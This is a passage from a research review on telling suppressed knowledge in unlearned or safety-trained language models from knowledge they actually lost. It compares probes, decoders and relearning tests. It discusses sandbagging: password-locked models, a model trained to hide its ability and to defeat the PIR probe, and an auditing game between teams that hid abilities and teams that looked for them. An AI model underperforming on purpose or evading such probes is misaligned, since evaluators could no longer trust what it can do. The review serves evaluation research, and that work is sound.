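| Qwen2.5-7B after NPO | 0.38 | 0.35 |

Dingeto concludes that PIR separates a model that refuses to answer from one that cannot. The contrast is large, but the RMU result is imprecise. The score of 0.39 is still 0.04 above the baseline, which is 8% of the original 0.50 margin. The 95% interval runs from 0.30 to 0.49, so as much as 28% of the signal could have survived. The drop was also smaller on Zephyr-7B, from 0.91 to 0.46 with RMU and 0.51 with NPO. The effect was not always confined to the target, since unlearning cybersecurity also weakened the chemistry signal.

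The recognition direction also affects what the model answers. When Dingeto added it to the states at a wrong option, Gemma-2-9B chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. Adding the direction that directly promotes the option's letter at the same place had no effect. PIR therefore detects something the model uses before it chooses a letter.

### Does looking inside beat watching the output?

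An evaluator who audits a model will not always have an answer key. Dingeto therefore built a detector that needs only PIR's scores and the option the model chose:

gap = highest r_j − r of the chosen option.

In the invented example, the model chose A, so the gap is 4.0 − 2.5 = 1.5. A large gap suggests that the model recognises a better answer than the one it gave. This detector's recognition direction comes from the unaltered version of the same model.

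Dingeto compared the gap with methods that use only the model's outputs, such as how evenly it spreads its probability over the options. Each figure is the chance that a detector scores a question whose answer the model is concealing above one whose answer it does not know, so random guessing would give 0.5.

| Altered Gemma-2-9B | PIR gap | Option text only | Output behaviour | PIR and output combined |
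|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by Dingeto to fail without a trigger | 0.718 | 0.517 | 0.645 | not reported |
| Password-locked | 0.892 | 0.660 | 0.845 | 0.929 |
| Circuit-broken | 0.848 | 0.621 | 0.860 | 0.899 |

Internal states help most when a model is confidently wrong. For the circuit-broken model, monitoring outputs worked as well as monitoring internal states. Both externally built models gave their wrong answers with low confidence, which made those answers easy to spot. In a separate test on Gemma-2-9B, detection from outputs fell from 0.99 to 0.68 as the wrong answers became more confident, while PIR stayed near 0.95.

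### Retraining a decoder on every layer

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, came to a much less reassuring conclusion about unlearning. Their probe writes out an answer instead of choosing an option. For each layer, they copied the model's output layer, the part that turns a state into probabilities for the next token. They trained the copy to produce the forgotten answers directly from that layer's states, while the rest of the model stayed fixed. Training minimised

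−Σ_t log P(a_t | state after the question and the answer's earlier tokens),

where a_t is the t-th token of the correct answer. They used 80% of the forgotten questions for training and tested on the other 20%.

They tried this on questions about 20 invented authors, on news articles, and on WMDP biology questions reworded to need a written answer. For almost every unlearning method, the decoder recovered more information from the internal states than the model gave in its output. For example, when asked what year a television presenter hosted Elton John's stag party, the model answered 2004 after unlearning with NPO, but the decoder reading layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005.

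RMU did particularly badly at removing knowledge. It lowered multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP biology to 31.2%, compared with 42.5% for NPO, but the written-answer decoder recovered more from the RMU model. A model can fail a multiple-choice test because unlearning has disrupted how it ranks the answer letters, even though its internal states still contain much of the content.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also proved that a model's states can hold information that never reaches its output. Suppose a state has two numbers, (x, y), and the output layer scores two possible words as x + y and y. The words' probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, which is x, so changing y doesn't affect them. If y holds the sensitive fact, someone could recover it by reading the state but not from the output.

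The general result concerns a direction in the state whose effect on the scores differs from a uniform shift by at most ε. The information that reaches the next word is then at most ε² × Var(μ), where μ is the part of the state along that direction that depends on the sensitive fact. The state itself carries at least

½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²),

where N(μ) measures the spread of that signal and τ² the noise around it. If N(μ) is three times τ², the state carries at least one bit, enough to settle a yes-or-no question, even if ε is zero. The proof establishes that such hiding is possible, not that any particular unlearning method does it.

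### How both findings can hold

Dingeto uses the word "erased" differently from Reisizadeh and colleagues. Dingeto counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back while the weights stay fixed, and does not claim that retraining could never restore it. Reisizadeh and colleagues count knowledge as present if a decoder trained for the purpose can extract it from any layer. A model's internal states could contain a fact in a form that its later layers cannot use. Prompting would then fail and PIR might detect nothing, but a newly trained decoder could still recover the fact.

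Their decoders also differ greatly in power. PIR uses a single direction, which Dingeto could estimate well from as few as ten known questions. An output layer for Zephyr-7B has about 131 million weights (4,096 × 32,000) and can use complicated patterns that PIR would miss.

*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) shows this kind of disagreement within a single experiment. Kaleem trained two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B, on the birth cities of invented people, then made them forget some of the cities. For comparison, Kaleem trained other copies without those facts, and also built models that certainly still held them by unlearning only the upper layers and freezing everything below.

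Asking questions barely distinguished these hidden-knowledge models from the never-taught ones, with scores of 0.51 to 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing. Linear probes scored 0.81 to 0.91, so they could detect knowledge that was known to be there. But after RMU and NPO had changed Qwen3 more widely, linear probes put the forgotten facts close to the level of a model that had never learned them, even though brief retraining restored the facts much faster than it taught them to such a model.

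The logit lens, a relative of the tuned lens that needs no training, produced a third result. On the RMU model it scored 0.76 in the middle layers, where the linear probe had scored 0.54, so the two methods gave conflicting evidence about whether a trace of the fact remained. For NPO, the lens put the correct city below the never-taught level. These results come from tiny models and one-word facts, but they suggest that a linear probe's failure to find a fact is poor evidence that the fact was erased.

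Whether a model's internal states still reveal the answer also depends on which layers a method changes. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that unlearning barely altered the first two-thirds of a model's layers and acted mostly near the output. Such a method would leave facts in the earlier layers, where a decoder could find them. RMU instead scrambles states at a chosen layer. PIR's signal appears only in the middle layers, peaking at layer 24 of Gemma-2-9B, so scrambling an earlier layer could remove the signal even if later weights still held the facts.

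The findings still partly conflict. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) reports that even linear methods can still read forgotten data, whereas Li and colleagues' linear probes found almost nothing. Differences in models, data and unlearning methods probably explain part of this, and nobody has run all the probes on the same models.

### Could the decoder have learned the answers itself?

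A powerful decoder may succeed because it learned the facts during its own training. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, warns that a probe can memorise its training data instead of reading the model. Testing on new questions helps only if they cannot be answered from the old ones. Reisizadeh and colleagues had 400 questions about 20 authors, and they describe splitting the questions, not the authors, into training and test sets. A decoder that had learned an author's nationality and genre from 16 questions might do fairly well on the other four.

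Hewitt and Liang designed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave the probe a control task with random labels, which it could learn only by memorising, and compared the scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A researcher could assign each invented author a random city that the model has never seen linked to that author. The decoder would be trained on some questions about an author's city and tested on differently worded ones. If it gave the real birthplace 60% of the time and the random city 45% of the time, its selectivity would be 15 percentage points, and most of its apparent success could be memorisation. In Hewitt and Liang's test on labelling parts of speech, simple linear probes were more selective than larger ones of similar accuracy.

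For hazardous biology, the better control is to train the same decoder on a model that never learned the material. Reisizadeh and colleagues compare their decoders' scores only with the models' outputs and with the original model, so we cannot tell how well the decoders would have scored on a model without that knowledge. Their central result is plausible, but its size is uncertain. Kaleem avoided this problem by testing linear probes only on people absent from their training data and by comparing every score with the score from a model that was never taught the material.

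Researchers can rarely be certain that a real model doesn't know something. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) came close in *LUMOS* by using OLMo 2, whose training data are public. Linear probes scored 71% to 83% on facts in that data but only 51% to 64% on events that happened after the data ended. The drop is good evidence that the probes were detecting the model's knowledge, but it may be exaggerated because the later set included only questions that every version of OLMo 2 had failed to answer correctly in writing.

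Another way to avoid the problem is to train no decoder. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) took a model's internal state for a question that names something, such as Harry Potter, and subtracted the state for the same question with the name removed. The differences from many questions point in similar directions for a known subject and scatter for an invented one. The best measures of this scatter separated Harry Potter from invented authors in all ten models tested. The method can show that a model is familiar with a subject, but not whether it knows a particular fact about it.

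### What a silent readout leaves open

PIR cannot distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had, because PIR stays at the baseline in both cases. An evaluator who finds no sign of the knowledge in the finished model has to test earlier versions, or comparable models, to learn which case applies.

Someone can also train a model to defeat PIR. Dingeto trained one to fail unless given a trigger and to suppress the recognition signal. The model still answered 71% of the questions correctly with the trigger. Without it, PIR's accuracy fell to 0.34 against a baseline of 0.31, and a more powerful non-linear probe did no better. The model's answers still revealed the underperformance, because only 11% were correct, well below the rate for guessing. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a contest between teams that hid abilities and teams that looked for them, also found that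 internal methods worked better than outputs alone but were fallible. Developers have no reason to train against a probe during ordinary safety training, so this weakness matters more for detecting deliberate underperformance than for detecting suppressed knowledge of harmless chemistry.

PIR needs a list of candidate answers, which is a bigger obstacle in chemistry. Dingeto extended PIR to written trivia answers by sampling several replies from the model and using them as the options. On questions where an unaltered model had produced both right and wrong replies, PIR picked the right one 71% of the time, compared with 54% for a method that used only the text. But an open-ended problem, such as planning a synthesis, has no short list of possible answers.

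### Testing harmless chemistry

Nobody appears to have used PIR to test whether safety training suppresses answers to harmless chemistry questions. Dingeto tested models that had been instructed or specially trained to conceal answers, and models that had undergone unlearning, but did not test an ordinary safety-trained model on harmless questions.

The test is feasible for factual details. Take the earlier example of the reply about purifying benzoic acid that named no solvent. An evaluator could proceed as follows:

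1. Put the same written questions to the safety-trained model and its helpful-only version, and list the required points that only the helpful-only model covers.
2. Turn each missing point into a question with decoys. For the solvent, the options could be water, which is the usual choice, ethanol, acetone and hexane.
3. Compute the recognition direction from general questions that the safety-trained model answers correctly. Dingeto found that a direction from MMLU works almost as well on WMDP, and the reverse.
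4. Measure PIR's accuracy on the missing points, on points the model did write, and on questions it does not know.

Suppose PIR scores 0.70 on the missing points, 0.85 on the points the model wrote and 0.30 on unknown questions. If the model still holds a share s of the missing points, we would expect

0.85s + 0.30(1 − s) = 0.70,

which gives s = 0.73. About 73% of the missing detail would be suppressed, and the other 27% would be either lost or beyond PIR's reach. The calculation assumes that PIR works as well on chemistry near a hazard as on general questions. If safety training shifts the model's states on those topics, PIR would do worse there and the loss would look larger than it is. Running the same test on the helpful-only model would help to reveal that problem.

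The closest study, Shrivastava and Holtzman's *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025), covers social questions about countries, occupations and politicians that three chat models tend to refuse. Their probes took as input the models' internal states for a neutral sentence that only named the subject. On Gemma-2-9B, the probes' predictions usually had a correlation of about 0.7 with the answers the model gave when it did respond. Probes trained on the pretrained versions of the models sometimes worked on the chat versions too. The study shows that associations survive training, but many of the questions have no true answer, so it doesn't show that facts survive too.

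The transfer from pretrained models matters because outside researchers can often download a pretrained version but seldom a helpful-only one. They could use the pretrained version to check that a probe works before applying it to the safety-trained model. But a pretrained model has had no instruction training, so it would be a poor guide to the detail a full answer would have included. Developers have the helpful-only versions and could run the whole test.

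## How do comparisons and retraining separate suppression from lost knowledge?

An evaluator who cannot see a model's internal states can still learn a lot by asking a question in different ways or asking different versions of the model. Retraining takes more work, but it can recover knowledge that no question brings out.

### Asking the declined questions again

The least demanding test needs only ordinary access to a model. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) built it in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* to find out whether models decline the questions they would get wrong. In the first pass, the instructions allow the model to decline, and a grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or refused. In the second pass, the evaluator asks only the refused questions again, with instructions to answer every one.

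Pan and colleagues combine the two passes into a Refusal Index, the rank correlation between how likely a model is to refuse a question and how likely it is to get it wrong. An index of 1 means the model is most likely to refuse the questions it is most likely to get wrong, and 0 means refusal is unrelated to difficulty. Five open models averaged 0.48 on questions drawn from Wikipedia, so even ordinary refusals follow difficulty only loosely.

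A model that declines because of the topic should have an index near 0, because the questions it declines are no harder than the rest. As an invented example, suppose two models are each asked 100 harmless questions about pesticides. Each declines 20 and answers 60 of the other 80 correctly.

| Invented example | Declined questions right on the second pass | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 14 of 20 | about 0.08 |
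| Model B | 4 of 20 | about 0.70 |

Model A would have answered most of its refused questions correctly, so it lost 14 correct answers by refusing. Model B lost only four, because it would have got most of its refused questions wrong. The second pass doesn't show whether Model B lost that knowledge or never had it. But it removes the need to assume, as the earlier split of the accuracy drop did, that refused questions are as hard as the others.

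Pan and colleagues designed the method for short factual questions and refusals out of ignorance, and they did not test it on safety refusals. A model may also decline twice, in which case the evaluator learns nothing about what it knows. Thin answers are a bigger gap because they never reach the second pass. An evaluator can adapt the method by asking directly for each missing point. If a model recommends recrystallising benzoic acid without naming a solvent, the follow-up is "Which solvent would you use?" A model that replies "water" knew the fact and left it out. But every model leaves some things out to keep an answer short, so the number of recovered points means little until the evaluator has asked a version without safety training the same follow-ups.

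### Changing the wording and the format

Asking the same questions in multiple-choice form can show whether a model recognises answers it does not write, because the format reduces refusals. A correct choice is weaker evidence of retained knowledge than a correct reply to a follow-up question, because recognising an answer is easier than recalling it.

In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught small models invented facts, made them unlearn some of those facts, and compared them with reference models that had the same training without the facts to be unlearned. Some unlearned models matched the reference models on the phrasings used in training, but on new paraphrases they still gave the supposedly forgotten facts much more probability than the reference models did. An evaluator who tests only one phrasing may therefore mistake suppression of that phrasing for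 loss of the fact.

Faulty test code can also make a model appear to have lost knowledge. In an early version of Kaleem's experiments, a mistake in how the code padded short prompts made GPT-2 Small score 38% on a set of facts. With the mistake fixed, it scored 100% on the same facts.

### Comparing with the model before safety training

Asking again can show that a model left out something it could have provided, but not that safety training was the reason. A developer can test for that by asking the same questions of the helpful-only version, or of a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from just before safety training, and comparing the answers. Each model should get several attempts at each question, and the graders should not know which model wrote which answer.

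A gap between the two models shows that the training they do not share made a difference. It does not show whether the missing knowledge is hidden or gone, so the comparison works best together with follow-up questions. Suppose, in another invented example, that a set of harmless chemistry questions calls for 200 points in total:

| Invented example | Points in the first answers | Points after follow-up questions |
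|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | 150 | 165 |
| Safety-trained model | 110 | 158 |
| Gap | 40 | 7 |

Follow-up questions close 33 points of the 40-point gap between the safety-trained and helpful-only models, and those 33 points are suppression. The other 7 are apparent loss of knowledge. The helpful-only model also gained 15 points from the follow-ups, so an evaluator who asked them only of the safety-trained model would have counted its entire 48-point gain as suppression.

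Outside researchers who use the pretrained version instead face a further problem, because that version can refuse too. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models, which have had pretraining but no chat training. The base models refused 48% on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. One of the three, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on text collected before ChatGPT's release and still refused about half. The developers of the other two may have filtered the pretraining data or added text written by other models, so those models may in effect have had some safety training during pretraining.

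This matters less for harmless questions. Base and chat models both refused only 3% of the harmless requests, but those were everyday requests, not questions about topics close to a hazard. Kissane and colleagues also identified refusals by their opening phrases, which would miss vague answers from either kind of model.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

If a model still gets a question wrong after follow-ups, rewording and a change of format, it may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have knowledge that questioning can't bring out. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) proposed a relearning test to tell these apart. An evaluator briefly retrains the model on some facts from the field, then tests it on other facts that were left out of the retraining. If the model can now answer questions about those other facts,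 it had never lost them.

The test works only if the two sets of facts are independent. Deeb and Roger give the founding year of the World Health Organization as an example, since a model could not work out from other events whether it was 1948 or 1949. They consider a fact removed only if the model's weights contain no information about it, meaning that the weights would be the same, apart from chance, if the true answer had been different.

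In their main experiments, they applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, retrained it on 628 multiple-choice questions, and tested it on 157 others. They measured the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

For facts the model learned in pretraining, such as the years of historical events, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. Deeb and Roger conclude that unlearning had mostly hidden the facts. They also taught a model made-up birth years for fictional people, then made it unlearn them. Two of the three methods then had recovery rates under 35%, while RMU's stayed high. Tests on newly taught facts may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

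Even a model that has completely lost the knowledge would have a recovery rate well above zero, because it can guess. When Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen the birth years, it reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the ones left out of retraining. If a model that knew the birth years scored about 98%, as one did in a later experiment, total loss would give a recovery rate of about 32%, so a rate under 35% is roughly what to expect from it.

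Subtracting the score of a model that never learned the field fixes this:

adjusted recovery = (tested model − never-taught model) ÷ (original model − never-taught model),

with every score taken after the same retraining. The invented numbers below are for four-option questions about harmless facts from industrial chemistry, such as which indicator suits a titration. Cases 1 and 2 are two possible results for the safety-trained model.

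| Invented example | Untouched facts before retraining | Untouched facts after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | 82% | 84% |
| Never-taught model | 27% | 32% |
| Safety-trained model, case 1 | 50% | 79% |
| Safety-trained model, case 2 | 50% | 55% |

In case 1, adjusted recovery rises from 42% before retraining to (79 − 32) ÷ (84 − 32), or 90%, afterward, so most of the missing knowledge was suppressed. In case 2, it rises only from 42% to 44%, which points to loss. The simple recovery rate for case 2, 55 ÷ 84 or 65%, would make it look as if the model still had about two-thirds of the field's knowledge.

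Comparing final scores is also safer than comparing gains. The helpful-only model gains only 2 points because it has little left to gain. Kaleem measured gains on a scale where a never-taught model scored 0 and a model that still knew the facts scored 1. On that scale, a model unlearned with RMU scored 3.2.

### When knowledge comes back, and when it stays hidden

Unlearned knowledge can come back even when the retraining text does not contain it. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, made a model unlearn the Harry Potter books and then retrained it on passages that never mentioned Hermione Granger. The retrained model could again name her as the character who campaigns for the rights of house-elves, a question it had answered with "Emily" before retraining.

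Retraining restores more when its text is closely linked to the missing fact. Hu and colleagues showed this with lists of first names in which "Mark" often followed "Anthony". After unlearning, they retrained the model on text that stopped at "Anthony". When the original lists contained seven copies of the pair, the longest retraining brought "Mark" back every time. With three copies it did so 23% of the time, and with one copy it never did. Retraining on English women's names restored the pair in 20% of attempts, and retraining on gibberish restored it in 9%. A fact weakly linked to the retraining text may therefore stay missing even if the model still holds it.

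*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies shared sentence structure as the main reason that forgotten content returns after harmless retraining, so shared topic may matter less. This suggests an additional control for a chemistry test, in which an evaluator retrains a second copy of the model on history questions with the same sentence structure as the chemistry questions. History questions cannot teach a model which indicator to use, so if the chemistry facts return, the model must still have held them.

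A relearning test that fails to recover knowledge is weaker evidence than one that succeeds, because the knowledge may still be in the model. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* suppressed a secret phrase in a small model and then trained the model on background text from the same domain. The phrase did not return in fifty steps, although a probe could still detect it throughout. Training on the phrase itself brought it back in one step, while an unedited model needed two. Deeb and Roger expect the same problem wherever a method hides each fact in a separate part of the model, because recovering some facts would not help recover the others.

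The result can also depend on the test format. Hu and colleagues found that a model unlearned with RMU easily relearned multiple-choice answers, but they could not get it to complete sentences.

Many facts in chemistry follow from one another, so a model that relearns how some acids behave can work out how others do, which would look like recovery. The never-taught model shows how large this effect is. Deeb and Roger also acknowledge that their method cannot test skills, such as programming, because nobody can split a skill into independent facts. Planning a synthesis is also a skill, so a relearning test could show whether a model still knows the right solvents and indicators, but not whether it can still combine them into a workable procedure.

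### Finding a model that never learned the field

For hazardous knowledge, the natural control is a model that was never taught it because the material was filtered out of its training data. A control for harmless chemistry would have to lack the facts being tested, which is hard to arrange in a model trained on the whole web. Researchers have mostly avoided this problem by inventing facts, as Kaleem did with birth cities.

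A comparison needs more than one control model. Yang and Yeung rebuilt their reference models from scratch several times, and for one fact in ten, the loss (a measure of how improbable the answer is under the model) differed between builds by 0.93 nats or more. A nat is a unit of log-probability, and a difference of 0.93 means that one model gives the answer about two and a half times the probability that another does. Smaller differences between a tested model and one that was never taught the fact could therefore be chance.

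With such a control, an evaluator can run another check that needs only the probability each model assigns to the correct answer. A never-taught model should not rate the true answer as less likely than other answers of the same kind, but Kaleem's unlearned models did. On Qwen3-0.6B, the average log-probability of a person's true birth city was −11.4 in the never-taught model and about −70 in models that certainly still held the fact. Every unlearned model in the study showed this effect, including those in which linear probes found nothing.

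Some of the drop was general damage, which Kaleem measured using people none of the models had learned about. NPO also lowered the log-probability of these people's cities, by 10 to 17 nats, while RMU lowered it by only about 1 nat. Without this comparison, an evaluator would have attributed NPO's whole drop to the forgotten facts.

Kaleem presents Yang and Yeung's result as the same effect, but Yang and Yeung's models gave the facts they were meant to forget more probability than a model never taught them would, while Kaleem's gave them less. Together, the studies suggest that a probability well away from the never-taught level, in either direction, is a sign that the model has not truly forgotten. Nobody seems to have tried this test on ordinary safety training.

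### Models built to hide what they can do

Researchers can check these methods on models whose abilities they have deliberately hidden. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They used the password to measure each model's full ability, then tried to recover that ability without the password by training on good example answers.

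On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. MMLU, which is multiple-choice, needed a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. A relearning test that uses only a few multiple-choice questions could therefore miss suppression. Training on one subject usually recovered ability in the others, which supports the main assumption behind relearning tests. In a small separate experiment, models that learned to hide their ability from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to recover it as models that learned to do so later.

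Greenblatt and colleagues also found an early sign that retraining can produce false alarms. When they trained the locked models on the weak model's answers, scores still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Weak answers are unlikely to teach a skill, so some of the gain may have come from the training itself.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, tested how well investigators could tell hidden ability from real weakness. A red team prepared five models, two that hid ability and three honest ones that had odd habits or unexpectedly low scores. A blue team judged them first without retraining and later with it. To win, the blue team had to be at least 90% confident that each hiding model was hiding ability, and at most 50% confident that each honest model was.

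| Model | Truth | Blue team's confidence that it was hiding ability, without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid ability on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hid ability on computer-security tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team at first wrongly accused all three honest models, and it still accused two of them after it could retrain. It never had time to retrain Yew, which was a small ordinary model padded to look larger. In an easier trial game, the team accused none of the three honest models. The UK team warns that ten models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

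Retraining on one correct example fully restored the abilities that both hiding models had concealed, but it also improved models that weren't hiding anything. Baobab gained 10 points on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and an unmodified Llama model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Most models learned to win or draw nearly every game of noughts and crosses, because their opponent always played the same way and the example showed the winning moves.

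Retraining can also add new ability, so the size of a gain can overstate how much was suppressed. Oak improved by about 35 points on the computer-security tasks, but the password revealed only 13 points of hidden ability, so most of the gain was new. Developers can allow for this by giving the helpful-only model the same retraining, because its gains can't come from undoing safety training.

Training a model to stop refusing does not reliably restore its full ability. In the UK study, it brought refusals close to zero but recovered none of the hidden ability, and most scores fell. The UK team says earlier work, including the 2025 "Elicitation Game" study by Hofstätter and colleagues, had recovered hidden ability this way, and suggests that the earlier researchers used training examples much closer to the tests. A helpful-only model might likewise answer every question without performing at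 its full ability, so its score is a lower bound on the knowledge the safety-trained model could have had.

### Suppression is not sandbagging

Models that hide an ability behind a password are a useful stand-in for both sandbagging and suppression, but neither works quite like them. Sandbagging is deliberate, while suppression after safety training needs no intention and affects every user. We expect a sandbagging model to do worse when it recognises an evaluation, and a suppressed model to do about as badly when a student asks the same question in ordinary conversation.

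The UK team warns that developers could accidentally create hidden underperformance, for example through shallow unlearning or training that removes only explicit refusals. A model that no longer refuses might still give worse answers than it could.

Greenblatt and colleagues note that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models with naturally hidden abilities, because password-locked models have just practised the strong behaviour in training. They are probably also easier to unlock than models with suppressed chemistry ability. Those models have not specially practised giving full answers, so retraining may recover less of the ability.

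### A procedure for harmless chemistry

An evaluator could combine the tests as follows, stopping as soon as the answer is clear:

1. Write harmless questions in three groups: chemistry close to a hazard, such as how pesticides break down in soil; chemistry far from one, such as acid–base equilibrium; and physics of similar difficulty. Ask a chemist to confirm that they are harmless, and list the points that a full answer to each should contain.
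2. Check which system wrote each answer, and repeat the questions with any outside filter off if the developer allows it.
3. Put the questions to the safety-trained and helpful-only models several times each, and have graders count the required points without knowing which model wrote the answer.
4. Repeat the declined questions, and ask both models directly for each missing point.
5. Test whatever is still missing with fresh paraphrases and in multiple-choice form.
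6. If a gap remains, split the independent facts in two. Retrain copies of the safety-trained, helpful-only and never-taught models on one half, test them on the other, and repeat with different splits.

The results then point to a likely cause:

| First answers to chemistry close to a hazard | After follow-ups, rewording and multiple choice | After retraining on other facts | Physics | Likely cause |
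|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked, or written by a weaker model, but normal with the filter off | Not needed | Not needed | Unchanged | Outside filter |
| Refused, or fewer points than the helpful-only model | Most points return | Not needed | Unchanged | Suppression |
| Wrong, or fewer points than the helpful-only model | Little returns | Close to the helpful-only model | Unchanged | Suppression that questions cannot reach |
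| Wrong, or fewer points than the helpful-only model | Little returns | Close to the never-taught model | Unchanged | Knowledge loss |
| Wrong, or fewer points than the helpful-only model | Little returns | Similar in chemistry and physics | Falls by a similar amount | General damage |
| As poor as the helpful-only model's answers | Little returns in either model | Both close to the never-taught model | Unchanged | The model never knew |

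A real model will usually show several of these patterns at once, so the evaluator should classify individual points rather than the whole test. After subtracting the drop in physics scores, the evaluator can use chemistry questions far from hazardous topics to see how widely the remaining effect has spread.

The knowledge-loss row is the least certain, because a model may retain facts that none of these tests recover. An evaluator should report points in this row as apparent loss and list the tests that failed to recover them. Small samples also add uncertainty. A score based on 100 questions has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points, and one based on 400 has a margin of about 5. A three-point drop in chemistry caused by a safety measure would therefore be hard to detect with either test unless the evaluator compared the two models question by question.
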